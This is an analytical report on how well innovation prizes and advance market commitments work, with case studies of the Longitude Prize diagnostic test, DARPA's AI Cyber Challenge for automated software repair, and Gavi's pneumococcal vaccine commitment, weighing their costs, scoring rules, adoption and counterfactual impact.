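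This question is hard to answer mainly because nobody can observe when an invention would have arrived without its prize. Most large prizes are one-off events with no close comparison, and writers tend to choose famous ones. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan warns that the standard historical examples may mislead, including Britain's 1714 prize for a way to measure longitude at sea. There is also little theory to test, because economists have mostly studied prizes as a replacement for patents, while modern sponsors use them alongside patents.

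One modern study that does have a comparison group followed more than 1,600 scientists, some of whom had taken part in DARPA's 2005 contest for self-driving vehicles. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, participants gained 31% more distinct co-authors per year over the following decade than similar scientists who hadn't taken part. The contest seems to have created a research community, which is valuable, but the study doesn't show that self-driving cars came any sooner.

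The evidence had not changed much by 2026. Challenge Works, which has run over 100 prizes, calls them "a proven tool to spur innovation", yet it concedes in its review that robust evidence is lacking and that only a few studies make convincing comparisons. This concession deserves more weight than the claim, because Challenge Works has an interest in promoting prizes.

### Is private spending a benefit or a cost?

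Supporters of prizes often point out that entrants spend far more than the sponsor does. The standard example is the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a privately built crewed spacecraft. Its 26 teams together spent over $100 million. Challenge Works presents this leverage as one of the main benefits of prizes. Kudymowa and colleagues collected estimates, which they had not checked, that entrants spend 2 to 50 times the prize money. They guessed that 2 to 10 times was typical for large prizes.

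These figures are very rough. The list includes both a tenfold and a fortyfold estimate for the X Prize. The threefold estimate for the agricultural prizes compares the prize with the selling price of one machine, not the cost of developing it.

Even an accurate ratio would be hard to interpret. If the 26 X Prize teams had equal chances of winning, each team's expected winnings were about $385,000, but the average team spent at least $3.8 million. The publicity and the chance of later business may have made up the difference, in which case the prize prompted a lot of spending for its size. But the teams may have wanted to build spacecraft anyway. If they would have spent $80 million of the $100 million without the prize, it added only $20 million.

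Additional spending is also a cost to society, because the engineers could have worked on something else. Suppose a $10 million prize causes teams to spend $100 million that they would not otherwise have spent on the problem, and the result is worth $60 million. Society is $40 million worse off, although the sponsor can advertise a tenfold return. The losing teams' money is not wasted if they tested different ideas or went on to sell useful products. A funder would need to know how often that happened, which the ratio of spending to prize money does not show.

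The sponsor's own costs can also exceed the prize money. Kudymowa and colleagues quote an expert on cultural prizes who thought a $50,000 award might cost $500,000 or more to run properly, including publicity.

### A prize for better use of antibiotics

The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, which opened in 2014, is a good test case for prizes for defensive technology. Unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, so a diagnostic test that prevents their use protects people other than the patient. The prize offered £8 million for a cheap, accurate test that could show within minutes whether an infection was bacterial and which antibiotic would treat it. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and the government agency Innovate UK funded the prize, and Challenge Works ran it.

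The contest took twice as long as planned. The original deadline was September 2019, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The global race to combat antimicrobial resistance*. In April 2022 the organisers announced that if no test met the 30-minute limit by that September, they would accept tests that took up to an hour (Longitude Prize's *60-minute diagnostic tests tackling antibiotic resistance*, 2022). In June 2024 they gave the £8 million to Sysmex Astrego for the PA-100, a test for urinary tract infections. It detects bacteria in 15 minutes and identifies a suitable antibiotic within 45, so it would have failed the original 30-minute limit.

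Relaxing the limit was reasonable, since a 45-minute test is still far faster than laboratory results, which take two or three days. But it was hard on any team that had dropped out because 30 minutes looked impossible. Nesta's case study, *Longitude Prize on AMR*, says that the first-past-the-post format attracted a wide range of teams but made it difficult to sustain momentum. Challenge Works now runs its prizes in stages and supports the teams that advance.

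The winning test works, with limits. *Bacteriuria and phenotypic antimicrobial susceptibility testing in 45 min*, its first clinical evaluation, involved 278 women. The test detected 84% of confirmed infections by the bacteria it covers and almost never gave a false alarm. *Real-world evaluation of a rapid point-of-care urine analyser Sysmex PA-100* (Murphy, Outteridge and colleagues, 2026) measured a detection rate of only 64% at a London clinic, though it had just 22 samples and some fell outside the test's intended use.

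It is less clear whether the test reduces antibiotic use. In *Impact of PA-100 AST System Rapid Antibiotic Susceptibility Test on Antibiotic Prescription*, Martínez-Berganza Asensio, Largo-Rojo and colleagues (2026) analysed 199 samples from a health centre in Madrid. Doctors who saw the test results prescribed fosfomycin, the usual drug, in 38% of cases, compared with 66% among doctors who didn't. About a fifth of the infections the test detected were resistant to fosfomycin. Total prescribing fell by more than 10%, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance because doctors often treated patients with symptoms even when the test found no bacteria. The researchers did not check whether the patients recovered.

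*Point of care antimicrobial susceptibility testing*, a 2026 review, lists the test as the only approved device of its kind on the market. But England's health service has not adopted it for routine use. NICE's *Point-of-care tests for urinary tract infections to improve antimicrobial prescribing*, guidance from the body that advises the service, still recommended waiting for more evidence in 2026. NICE wants to know, among other things, whether the results come fast enough to improve prescribing. A randomised trial of 984 women should help answer this, but the registry ISRCTN (2026) gives the trial's completion date as December 2027, thirteen years after the prize opened.

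The organisers paid for a device that met technical criteria and took the risk that few doctors would use it. A sponsor can avoid that risk by tying payment to sales. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Most of the money depended on the winner selling 250,000 units by 1997. Whirlpool won the technical contest, but sales fell short and, according to Williams, it never received the prize. This protected the sponsors' money, but a developer who bears the sales risk as well as the technical risk will want a larger prize.

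The urine test might not exist without the contest. Johan Elf, who founded the company behind it, says in Challenge Works' *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024) that his group at Uppsala University was developing measurement technology purely for basic science until it heard about the prize. The criteria then guided the group's work. As a winner quoted in the sponsor's press release, Elf is not impartial, but his account is specific and plausible. A prize should beat a grant in a case like this, because a funder looking for experts in antibiotic resistance could easily have overlooked a laboratory that wasn't working on it.

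More than 250 teams entered, and some needed money long before there was a winner. The organisers' help therefore included small seed grants to promising entrants, such as a team at the University of South Wales. That team did not win the £8 million prize, but it later raised private investment and became Llusern Scientific, which has developed its own infection tests.

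## What did DARPA's prize for automatic software repair deliver?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, paid teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on many of the same free components, so repairing them is a public good and prone to free riding. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste, who works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, calls open source "drastically underfunded". The fund later helped to check the contest's findings.

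ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research, joined in 2024 because attacks on hospitals were increasing. It committed $20 million to the prizes and to helping teams put their technology to use, according to its article *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

### Grants inside a prize

A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven. Each finalist then received $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that finished second. In the final in August 2025, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The two stages paid out $22.5 million, 62% of it before the final.

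The $2 million reward for doing well in the semifinal worked as push funding for the final. Lacrosse, which finished last with 9.6 points to the winner's 392.8, received the same $2 million as the other finalists. The money helped teams that could not have paid for a year's work in the hope of winning. DARPA also chose whom to fund by testing working systems, which provides better evidence than a grant application.

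DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for using their models, a total of $1.05 million. In return for the public money, all seven finalists had to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day DARPA announced the winners. This condition prevented a winner from using exclusive rights to price out hospitals, but left teams free to sell services based on their work.

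The organisers also changed the contest as they learned. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, which penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final. They also held three unscored practice rounds before the final's scored round, which they and the teams used to fix faults that could have ruined it.

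### Six points for a patch

In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, looking for flaws that the organisers had planted in copies of real programs. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system earned 2 points for proving a flaw existed with an input that reliably crashed the program, 6 for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking anything else, and 1 for correctly judging whether someone else's bug report was true.

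These values fell steadily to half by the deadline, which was six or twelve hours after each challenge opened. A system could also earn a bonus by stating which proof and which patch belonged to the same flaw. The bonus was half the points for the two together, but a wrong match lost points. Finally, the organisers multiplied the score for each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate.

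In a challenge with one flaw, a system that immediately submits a working proof and patch, and matches them correctly, earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. If it does all this at the last moment, it earns 6. If it submits all three immediately but the patch doesn't fix the flaw, it gets 2 points for the proof and loses 1 for the bad match. Only one of its three submissions was accurate, so the multiplier cuts the remaining point to 0.8.

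This was a sensible way to reward defence, since a proof without a patch leaves the hard work to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The rules also made it hard to score with a superficial fix. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of the same flaw, so a patch that blocked one crash but left others possible earned nothing. They banned patches that hid a flaw instead of repairing it.

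But the penalty for inaccuracy was mild. A system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points, because the organisers wanted teams to experiment. Theori, a security company, got only 44% of its submissions right and lost 16.3 points. Without the penalties it would have beaten Trail of Bits by 7 points, so inaccuracy dropped it from second place to third and reduced its prize by $1.5 million. It still placed that high with only about a third of its patches accurate. Most of the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, which would probably have made a real maintainer stop reading them. In the competition, the multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so flooding one project did little harm to a team's total.

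The guide lists adoption by open-source projects among the contest's objectives, but the scoring gave no points for it. Teams also gained nothing by spending less than their budget. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $103,300 on computing and models during the final, more than three times as much as Theori.

### Was it 63 flaws or 70?

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported these results as shares of 70 planted flaws. The organisers later found that there had been only 63, which raised both percentages without changing what the systems had done:

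| Result | Flaws | Share of 70 | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

DARPA's corrected announcement also says in one place that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified. That is a mistake, since they patched 43 of the 54, or 80%.

These percentages all combine the work of seven systems, and a hospital would probably run only one. Trail of Bits reports that its system, the second best, found 28 flaws and patched 19. Even if all of those were planted flaws, the system found at most 44% of the planted flaws and patched at most 30%.

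In the semifinal, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of the year's $14 million in funding, because the final used different programs and more generous rules for patches, and the teams had newer commercial models.

DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define a task as one successful proof, patch, report assessment or match, so repairing a single flaw could count as several successes, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven systems spent $359,000 in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that they patched. This second figure overstates the cost of a patch, because the teams duplicated one another's work and also did other tasks. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems, whereas a bug bounty has to pay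 for the researcher's time and skill. DARPA's comparison with bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, is therefore unconvincing.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these and patches for 11. Later counts are higher, and Woeste says engineers reproduced 27. Not all of them mattered for security. Some were outside what the projects try to protect against, and maintainers had already fixed others. According to one program's documentation, users should expect the kind of errors the systems had reported.

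### What the ranking measured

The most thorough analysis of the contest is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the competition database and the code of all seven systems. They include members of Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest, so they are not independent, but several of their findings are unflattering to the contest.

Zhang's team tested simple tools on the same 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing (testing with unusual inputs) found 34 of them. Claude Code, a general-purpose commercial coding tool, correctly patched 33 when given a proof of each flaw. These were ideal conditions, since the tools didn't have to handle dozens of challenges at once or manage their own computers. The team still concludes that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

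Most finalists' systems were unreliable. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. A bug kept another team's system from submitting most of its patches. Team Atlanta built most of its lead while its closest rivals' systems were down.

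The result is still fair, because a repair system that crashes is of little use, but the scores are poor evidence of which techniques work best. Together, the finalists' systems found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Zhang's team attributes most of this improvement to language models, which can infer what kind of input a program expects.

Patch quality is a more serious concern. Of 53 patches by Claude Code that passed every automatic test, human reviewers judged 20 to be wrong. One patch from the simple tools stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The finalists mostly did better, and about 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate. But the contest relied heavily on automatic tests, so some of the 43 successful repairs might not have satisfied a careful maintainer.

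Newer models have not solved this problem. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password. Both models had low rates of fixing a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. The researchers chose complex flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete information, so the models would probably do better on routine repairs. The results are still a good reason to have an engineer review each patch.

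### From invention to adoption

The released code was hard to use. More than six months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described all seven systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and depended on a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Each team had also built its system as a single block, so users couldn't combine one team's method for finding flaws with another's method for repairing them.

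Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, had reason to emphasise these problems because they were introducing software to solve them. Their own comparison lists three systems with versions that run on a single machine, including Trail of Bits' Buttercup, which the company says can run on a laptop. "Largely unusable" therefore seems too harsh for some of the systems, but it is a fair criticism of the contest's design. DARPA could have required every finalist to run on an ordinary computer or use a common interface.

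The new software, OSS-CRS, lets different systems run locally and share results. Chin's team used it to run the winning system on eight open-source projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. The Open Source Security Foundation took over hosting the software in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes the move as a step towards making the contest's breakthroughs usable in the real world.

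DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million after the final for teams that used their systems on important software. Each team could earn up to $200,000. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the agencies had awarded $830,000 of this by the time the scheme ended in March. The teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite.

That works out at $10,000 per flaw. According to the article, a team could earn at most $10,000 per project, which would fit the total only if several teams often received money for the same project. DARPA left 41% of the bonus money unspent. The article doesn't explain why, though it does describe how slowly some organisations adopted the technology.

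Some finalists continued their work without the bonus. Woeste reports that the team behind FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, has found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. This is better evidence of usefulness than the contest score because maintainers accepted the findings. But it mostly shows inventors running their own tools on other people's code, and doesn't show that many maintainers or companies have started using the tools.

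Operators of critical infrastructure have been especially slow to adopt the technology. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators didn't understand how the technology would work on their systems, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

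The most successful partnership was between Trail of Bits and the US health department, on flaws in medical devices. The company still had to build an entirely new system, because the contest had supplied readable source code and the software inside medical devices usually comes only as machine code. The government is still a customer for the finalists' work. In September 2026, Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026) announced a project on military communications for Xint, the commercial version of Theori's system. But DARPA sponsored the contest, so its purchase is weak evidence of wider demand.

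The bonus rewarded use more directly than any other part of the programme, but it was only about a twentieth the size of the whole prize pot, which Woeste puts at $30.5 million. A sponsor that cared mainly about adoption could have withheld much more of the money until maintainers had accepted patches or operators had installed the tools, much as the refrigerator prize of the 1990s tied payment to sales. The teams would then have carried more risk, including that a hospital's legal department would refuse them access, and some might not have entered.

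### Would commercial models have got there anyway?

Commercial models soon found far more flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within about a month. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run of its automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

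Automatic discovery and repair of software flaws would very likely have arrived without DARPA, because AI companies had strong commercial reasons to develop it and the contest's systems depended on commercial models. The prize may have brought it forward by months. Its effect would be larger if the AI companies, which helped with the contest, also learned from it, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

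DARPA can argue more strongly that it paid for things the market would have supplied more slowly. The contest produced seven open-source systems, as well as experienced teams that have continued to repair free software. It also pushed teams to check their patches, which is valuable to operators who struggle to test repairs on unusual equipment.

The finalists also say their tools are much cheaper than the AI companies' products. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a commercial model and find only minor bugs. But Trail of Bits built one of the competing tools, and users of the open-source systems still have to pay for the models those systems call. Nobody has published a comparison of the finalists' tools and the commercial products on the same software.

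The organisers could have learned more about additionality by entering a simple system built from existing tools, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for future contests. The gap between its score and the finalists' would have shown roughly how much the teams' own inventions added, but not what those teams would have built without the prize.

### Attackers can download the tools too

The finalists' systems are dual use, and their code is free to everyone. DARPA's scoring favoured defence by making a patch worth three times as much as a proof of a vulnerability. But an attacker can ignore the patching function and needs only one flaw that defenders have not fixed.

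Defenders gain the advantage only if they repair flaws faster than attackers find them, and so far repairs are falling behind. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12%. The share should rise, since many of the reports were recent and patches take time.

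AI can worsen the shortage of maintainers' time. Chin and colleagues describe how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. A report with a tested patch is much more helpful than a warning alone, so DARPA was right to centre the contest on repair. But somebody still has to check that the patch is correct, and the prize money went to the teams that wrote the patches rather than the maintainers who had to review them.

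## How does an advance market commitment work, and what did the vaccine pilot show?

In an advance market commitment (AMC), donors pay only when somebody buys the product, whereas DARPA paid most of its prize money before anyone outside the contest had used the winning tools. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 to get companies to develop vaccines for malaria and other diseases of poor countries. The first AMC, a $1.5 billion pilot, instead paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated in 2007 killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

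### From pledge to payment

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, ran the pilot, and the UN children's agency UNICEF signed the contracts on its behalf. Gavi's *How it works* outlines the process, which had five main steps:

1. Five governments and the Gates Foundation made binding pledges totalling $1.5 billion.
2. The organisers set out what a vaccine had to do in a target product profile, and an independent committee decided which vaccines met it.
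3. Each manufacturer promised to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years. In return, it could claim the same share of the fund.
4. Countries ordered the vaccine and made a small copayment, $0.20 a dose for the poorest. The manufacturer received up to $7.00 for each early dose, half of it from the fund.
5. Once a manufacturer had used up its share of the fund, it had to keep selling at a "tail price" of no more than $3.50, which Gavi and the countries paid between them.

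The drug company GSK, for example, first promised 30 million doses a year. This was 15% of the target, so GSK could claim $225 million. That paid for a top-up of $3.50 a dose on about the first 64 million of the contract's 300 million doses. GSK would receive $7.00 for each of these and $3.50 for each of the rest, an average of $4.25. The higher early price was meant to repay some of the investment in research and factories, and the lower later price was meant to cover production.

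UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 4.5% of the doses in a ten-year contract: 20% of a year's supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. Manufacturers, however, had to supply whatever Gavi ordered, up to their commitment. In *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, Snyder, Begor and Berndt simulated the market in 2011 and found that even these small guarantees could greatly increase the supply manufacturers promised. A manufacturer that expected either full demand or none, with equal probability, would promise all 200 million doses with the guarantees and none without them.

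They also calculated that if manufacturers met the full target, Gavi would have to spend $6.3 billion on its part of the price, four times the $1.5 billion in the fund. Nobody had set that money aside, so a company considering the offer had to trust that donors would keep supporting Gavi for a decade.

### Why pay for capacity?

Vaccine makers had reason to fear hold-up, in which buyers demand lower prices once the factories are built. PATH's *Vaccine market-shaping 1980-2010* reports that UNICEF and other buyers pushed prices so low that one major manufacturer left the market and others warned that they could not continue. A study that UNICEF funded in 1993 found that about 85% of manufacturers' expenses were fixed or nearly so. Existing plants could not produce tens of millions of extra doses for poor countries, so companies would have to build new ones.

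*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models this problem. A firm builds capacity and then bargains with a donor who buys vaccines for a poor country. The firm pays for all the capacity but gets only a share β of the gains from trade. If a dose costs c to produce and the capacity to make it costs κ a year, the firm would ideally expand until one more dose is worth c + κ to the donor. Without an AMC, it stops earlier, when one more dose is still worth c + κ/β.

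Suppose production and capacity each cost $2 a dose, and the firm gets half the gains. The first dose each year is worth $8 to the donor, and the value of a further dose falls by $1 for every 50 million doses. The ideal output is 200 million doses, where one more is worth the $4 it costs. But the firm stops at 100 million, where one more is worth $6. Selling that dose creates a gain of $4 after production costs, and the firm's $2 share only just covers the capacity.

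Suppose the donor sets up a $2 billion fund that adds $4 to the price of every dose until the money runs out. Ignoring interest, a firm that makes 100 million doses a year empties the fund in five years, while one that makes 200 million empties it in two and a half, and both collect $2 billion. If the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the slower firm loses nothing by waiting, so the subsidy gives it no reason to build a bigger factory.

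The solution is to tie the money to capacity. A firm that promises half the target can then claim only half the fund, however long it waits. Applying the model's formulas to this example, with an interest rate of 5%, gives these results:

| Arrangement | Size of fund | Yearly capacity | Donor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AMC | None | 100 million doses | $5.0 billion |
| Subsidy on each dose until the fund runs out | $2.0 billion | 100 million doses | $4.0 billion |
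| Subsidy in proportion to capacity | $1.8 billion | 133 million doses | $5.3 billion |
| Payment only for the full 200 million | $2.0 billion | 200 million doses | $7.0 billion |

The plain subsidy leaves the donor $1 billion worse off than no AMC. The loss would be $2 billion, but the donor recovers half by bargaining for a lower price. Payment in proportion to capacity helps a little. The all-or-nothing contract is by far the best in this example, but to write it the donor would need to know the right quantity and the firm's costs. The donor also cannot simply pay for a factory, because a firm could build a shabby one and abandon it, or sell it for another use.

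The pilot used proportional payment, on the advice of a group of economists that included Kremer, Levin, Snyder and Berndt. In the 2011 simulation, a single manufacturer supplied 200 million doses a year under this rule and only 55 million under a plain subsidy. With two competing manufacturers, the plain subsidy did nearly as well, at 187 million. In the later model, a plain subsidy that earns interest adds no capacity even when several firms bargain with the donor. The results differ because the models use different assumptions about how firms compete and set prices, but linking payment to capacity is the safer choice in both.

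### Products that don't exist yet

The analysis so far applies to a vaccine that is nearly ready, where the main decision left is how much to produce. If nobody has invented the vaccine, a company first has to decide whether to try, and the size of the fund matters more than the payment rule. In the example, the firm would earn $1 billion without an AMC, after paying for capacity, so it wouldn't start research that cost $2 billion. The plain $2 billion subsidy, which was useless for the nearly finished vaccine, would add $1 billion to the firm's earnings after bargaining, just enough to make the research worthwhile. The donor would come out $4 billion ahead.

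Products that are still far from being developed are harder to specify, however. A vaccine could meet every written requirement and still be useless to patients. The donor can't be relied on to reject it, because the AMC money is already committed and the donor and the firm would both gain by approving the vaccine and splitting the money. Kremer and colleagues therefore see the country's copayment as a "kill switch". A health ministry that has to pay even a few cents a dose has a reason to refuse a useless product. The copayment also protects donors if the need disappears, for instance because the mosquitoes that carry malaria have been eradicated.

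Supporting a product that is still years from completion can cost a donor less than supporting one that is nearly ready, even though the donor must also help pay for research. By the time a vaccine is nearly ready, its maker knows much more than the donor about production costs and can hold out for a generous price. Years earlier, neither side knows the costs, so the donor has less need to overpay. The earlier commitment costs less overall only if this saving exceeds the extra research subsidy.

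Reserving money for a second or third supplier encourages competition but reduces the reward for being first. That may be worthwhile when a product is nearly finished, but if the product is still far from completion, the smaller reward could mean that nobody tries to develop it.

### Ten years of contracts

The pilot's planners first considered malaria but switched to pneumococcus because the disease was so deadly and they wanted quick results. Rich countries already had a vaccine against seven strains, and GSK and Wyeth (which Pfizer later bought) were testing vaccines that covered more of the strains common in poor countries.

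Gavi's *1st supply agreements* records every contract:

| Signed | Supplier | Doses promised a year | Share of fund | Tail price at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $225 million each | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $135 million each | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million | $3.40 |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million | $3.40, then $3.30 |
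| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The promises add up to 175 million doses a year, or 87.5% of the target. GSK and Pfizer were allocated $1.24 billion between them. They also cut the prices in their earlier contracts, GSK to $3.05 and Pfizer to $2.90 by 2019.

Supply grew more slowly than planned. As of July 2013, the contracts provided for 115 million doses in 2014, but Gavi later recorded 89 million. The final evaluation, which Gavi commissioned, found serious shortages in the first three or four years. It also found that Gavi and UNICEF had consistently overestimated demand, which made manufacturers trust their forecasts less.

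Even so, the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries by 2016, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020). The paper puts distribution at over 160 million doses a year by then, though Gavi's contract record shows only 134 million for 2016. By 2018 nearly half the children in eligible countries were getting all three doses. The biggest gap was India, which began using the vaccine only in 2017 and only in five states.

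Gavi closed the fund in 2020. Two days after Serum signed its contract, donors moved the remaining money to a new fund for Covid-19 (Usher 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). By the contract figures, that was $187.5 million. The supply contracts run until 2029.

Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) reports that nine low- and middle-income countries were using a $2 vaccine by April 2026. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in 2024 was 88% in the World Health Organization's South-East Asia region, 65% in Africa, 53% in the Eastern Mediterranean and 23% in the Western Pacific. These regions include many countries the AMC never covered. Serum has since promised to keep its price low. However, Gavi, which pays most of the tail price in the poorest countries, is still short of money, according to HEJNU's *Record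 pledges for Gavi at global immunisation summit but funding gap remains*.

### Did the AMC speed things up?

Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives by about 2020. At the programme's initial prices, saving a year of healthy life cost about $83, which is extremely cheap. These figures are for all the children vaccinated, but the AMC benefited only those who would otherwise have got the vaccine later or not at all.

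To estimate that, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a severe form of diarrhoea and which Gavi helped poor countries buy over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and measured how quickly the ratio rose. Gavi countries caught up with the world rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised against pneumococcus, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

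This is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in more than the AMC. Snyder and colleagues warned in 2011 that a shift in funding priorities and early safety concerns may have slowed the rotavirus vaccine. The pneumococcal programme also had $1.5 billion of extra money, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the AMC's design from that of spending more. Catching up with the rest of the world was also easier than it sounds, because worldwide coverage was below 50%.

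The result also depends heavily on the starting date. The comparison counts from 2008 for pneumococcal vaccine, but rich countries had been using the seven-strain version for years by then. Snyder's 2011 article reports that this version took nine years to get from industrialised countries to the first Gavi country. Counting from its launch would erase the five-year lead. There is a good argument for starting in 2008, though, because the older vaccine left out important strains.

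Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the pilot, acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual". Nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the AMC, or at what price. They argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding up adoption would have made the AMC worthwhile.

The AMC's cost-effectiveness depends on how much of the difference from rotavirus it caused. If it caused the whole difference, the $1.24 billion allocated to GSK and Pfizer comes to about $100 per year of healthy life, before paying for the doses. If it caused a tenth, the cost is about $1,000. That is still below $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi countries in 2009, which Kremer and colleagues use as the threshold for a highly cost-effective programme. But they also consider health programmes that save a year of healthy life for $150, and compared with those,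 $1,000 would be a poor return. These estimates exclude any benefits after 2018, which could lower the cost per year considerably.

Gavi's final evaluation used three other vaccines for comparison and drew on interviews with 71 experts. It concluded that the AMC had probably raised coverage and saved more lives, though demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so serious. Bringing vaccination forward by even a year or two would have saved many children. Chen et al. (2024), a modelling study of the vaccine's impact funded by Gavi and the Gates Foundation, found that countries that introduced the vaccine late had many preventable deaths.

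### Nearly finished vaccines, large companies

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has been the most persistent critic. The MSF Access Campaign (2020) accepts that the AMC increased supply, but objects that it chose a disease for which a vaccine already existed and so failed to speed up research. The timing supports this objection. European regulators approved GSK's new vaccine in March 2009, and Wyeth applied for an American licence the same month, a year before either company's product earned a subsidy. Jens Plahte reached the same conclusion from interviews with vaccine executives, which Navarro (2019) describes in *Research Synthesis*. Gavi's final evaluation also found no evidence of faster research on new vaccines, although it credits the AMC with encouraging multi-dose vials, which cut costs.

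The evaluation doesn't show that the AMC met its research goals, although Gavi (2020) quoted one of its directors saying, when Serum joined in June 2020, that the AMC had "achieved everything it set out to do". The designers' better defence is that an AMC for a nearly finished vaccine is supposed to pay for factories rather than research.

It is unclear how many factories the AMC led companies to build. The fund offered $7.50 for each dose of yearly capacity that a manufacturer promised. GSK's new plant in Singapore cost $411 million and could make 300 million doses a year, or about $1.40 per dose of yearly capacity. GSK opened the plant soon after the vaccine's approval in 2009, before signing a contract, and eventually promised less than a quarter of that capacity to the AMC. GSK may have built the plant because it expected the subsidy, which donors had announced in 2007, but it also had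 customers elsewhere.

The $7.50 had to cover more than construction. Companies bore the risk that Gavi would order less than they had promised to supply. Spare capacity could also weaken their bargaining position with richer countries. Snyder and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a total fixed cost of $4 per dose of capacity, which still leaves a generous margin.

The MSF Access Campaign puts the payment to GSK and Pfizer at $21 per child, compared with roughly $9 without the subsidy. The $21 figure is based on three doses at $7.00 each, but that price applied only to about the first fifth of the doses. The complaint still has some merit, because middle-income countries outside the programme were paying as much as $80 per child. Other critics thought UNICEF could have bought the same vaccines for less through its usual channels.

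MSF also objects to secrecy about costs and prices, and the designers' own experience supports that complaint. Their expert group interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants but still could not narrow down what a dose cost to make, so they had to set the price cap with little information about costs.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the right benchmark is the lowest price at which a company would take part, not its production cost. That price could be higher than the production cost, partly because a low price for Gavi might lead richer countries to demand discounts. Overpaying wastes some money but reduces the risk that companies stay out and children go without a vaccine. They calculate that a $2.00 price would have been better than $3.50 only if the chance of driving the companies away was below 1.5%. This assumes that the savings would have gone to programmes that only just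 count as highly cost-effective. If donors could have saved a year of healthy life for $150 elsewhere, the threshold would have been 25%.

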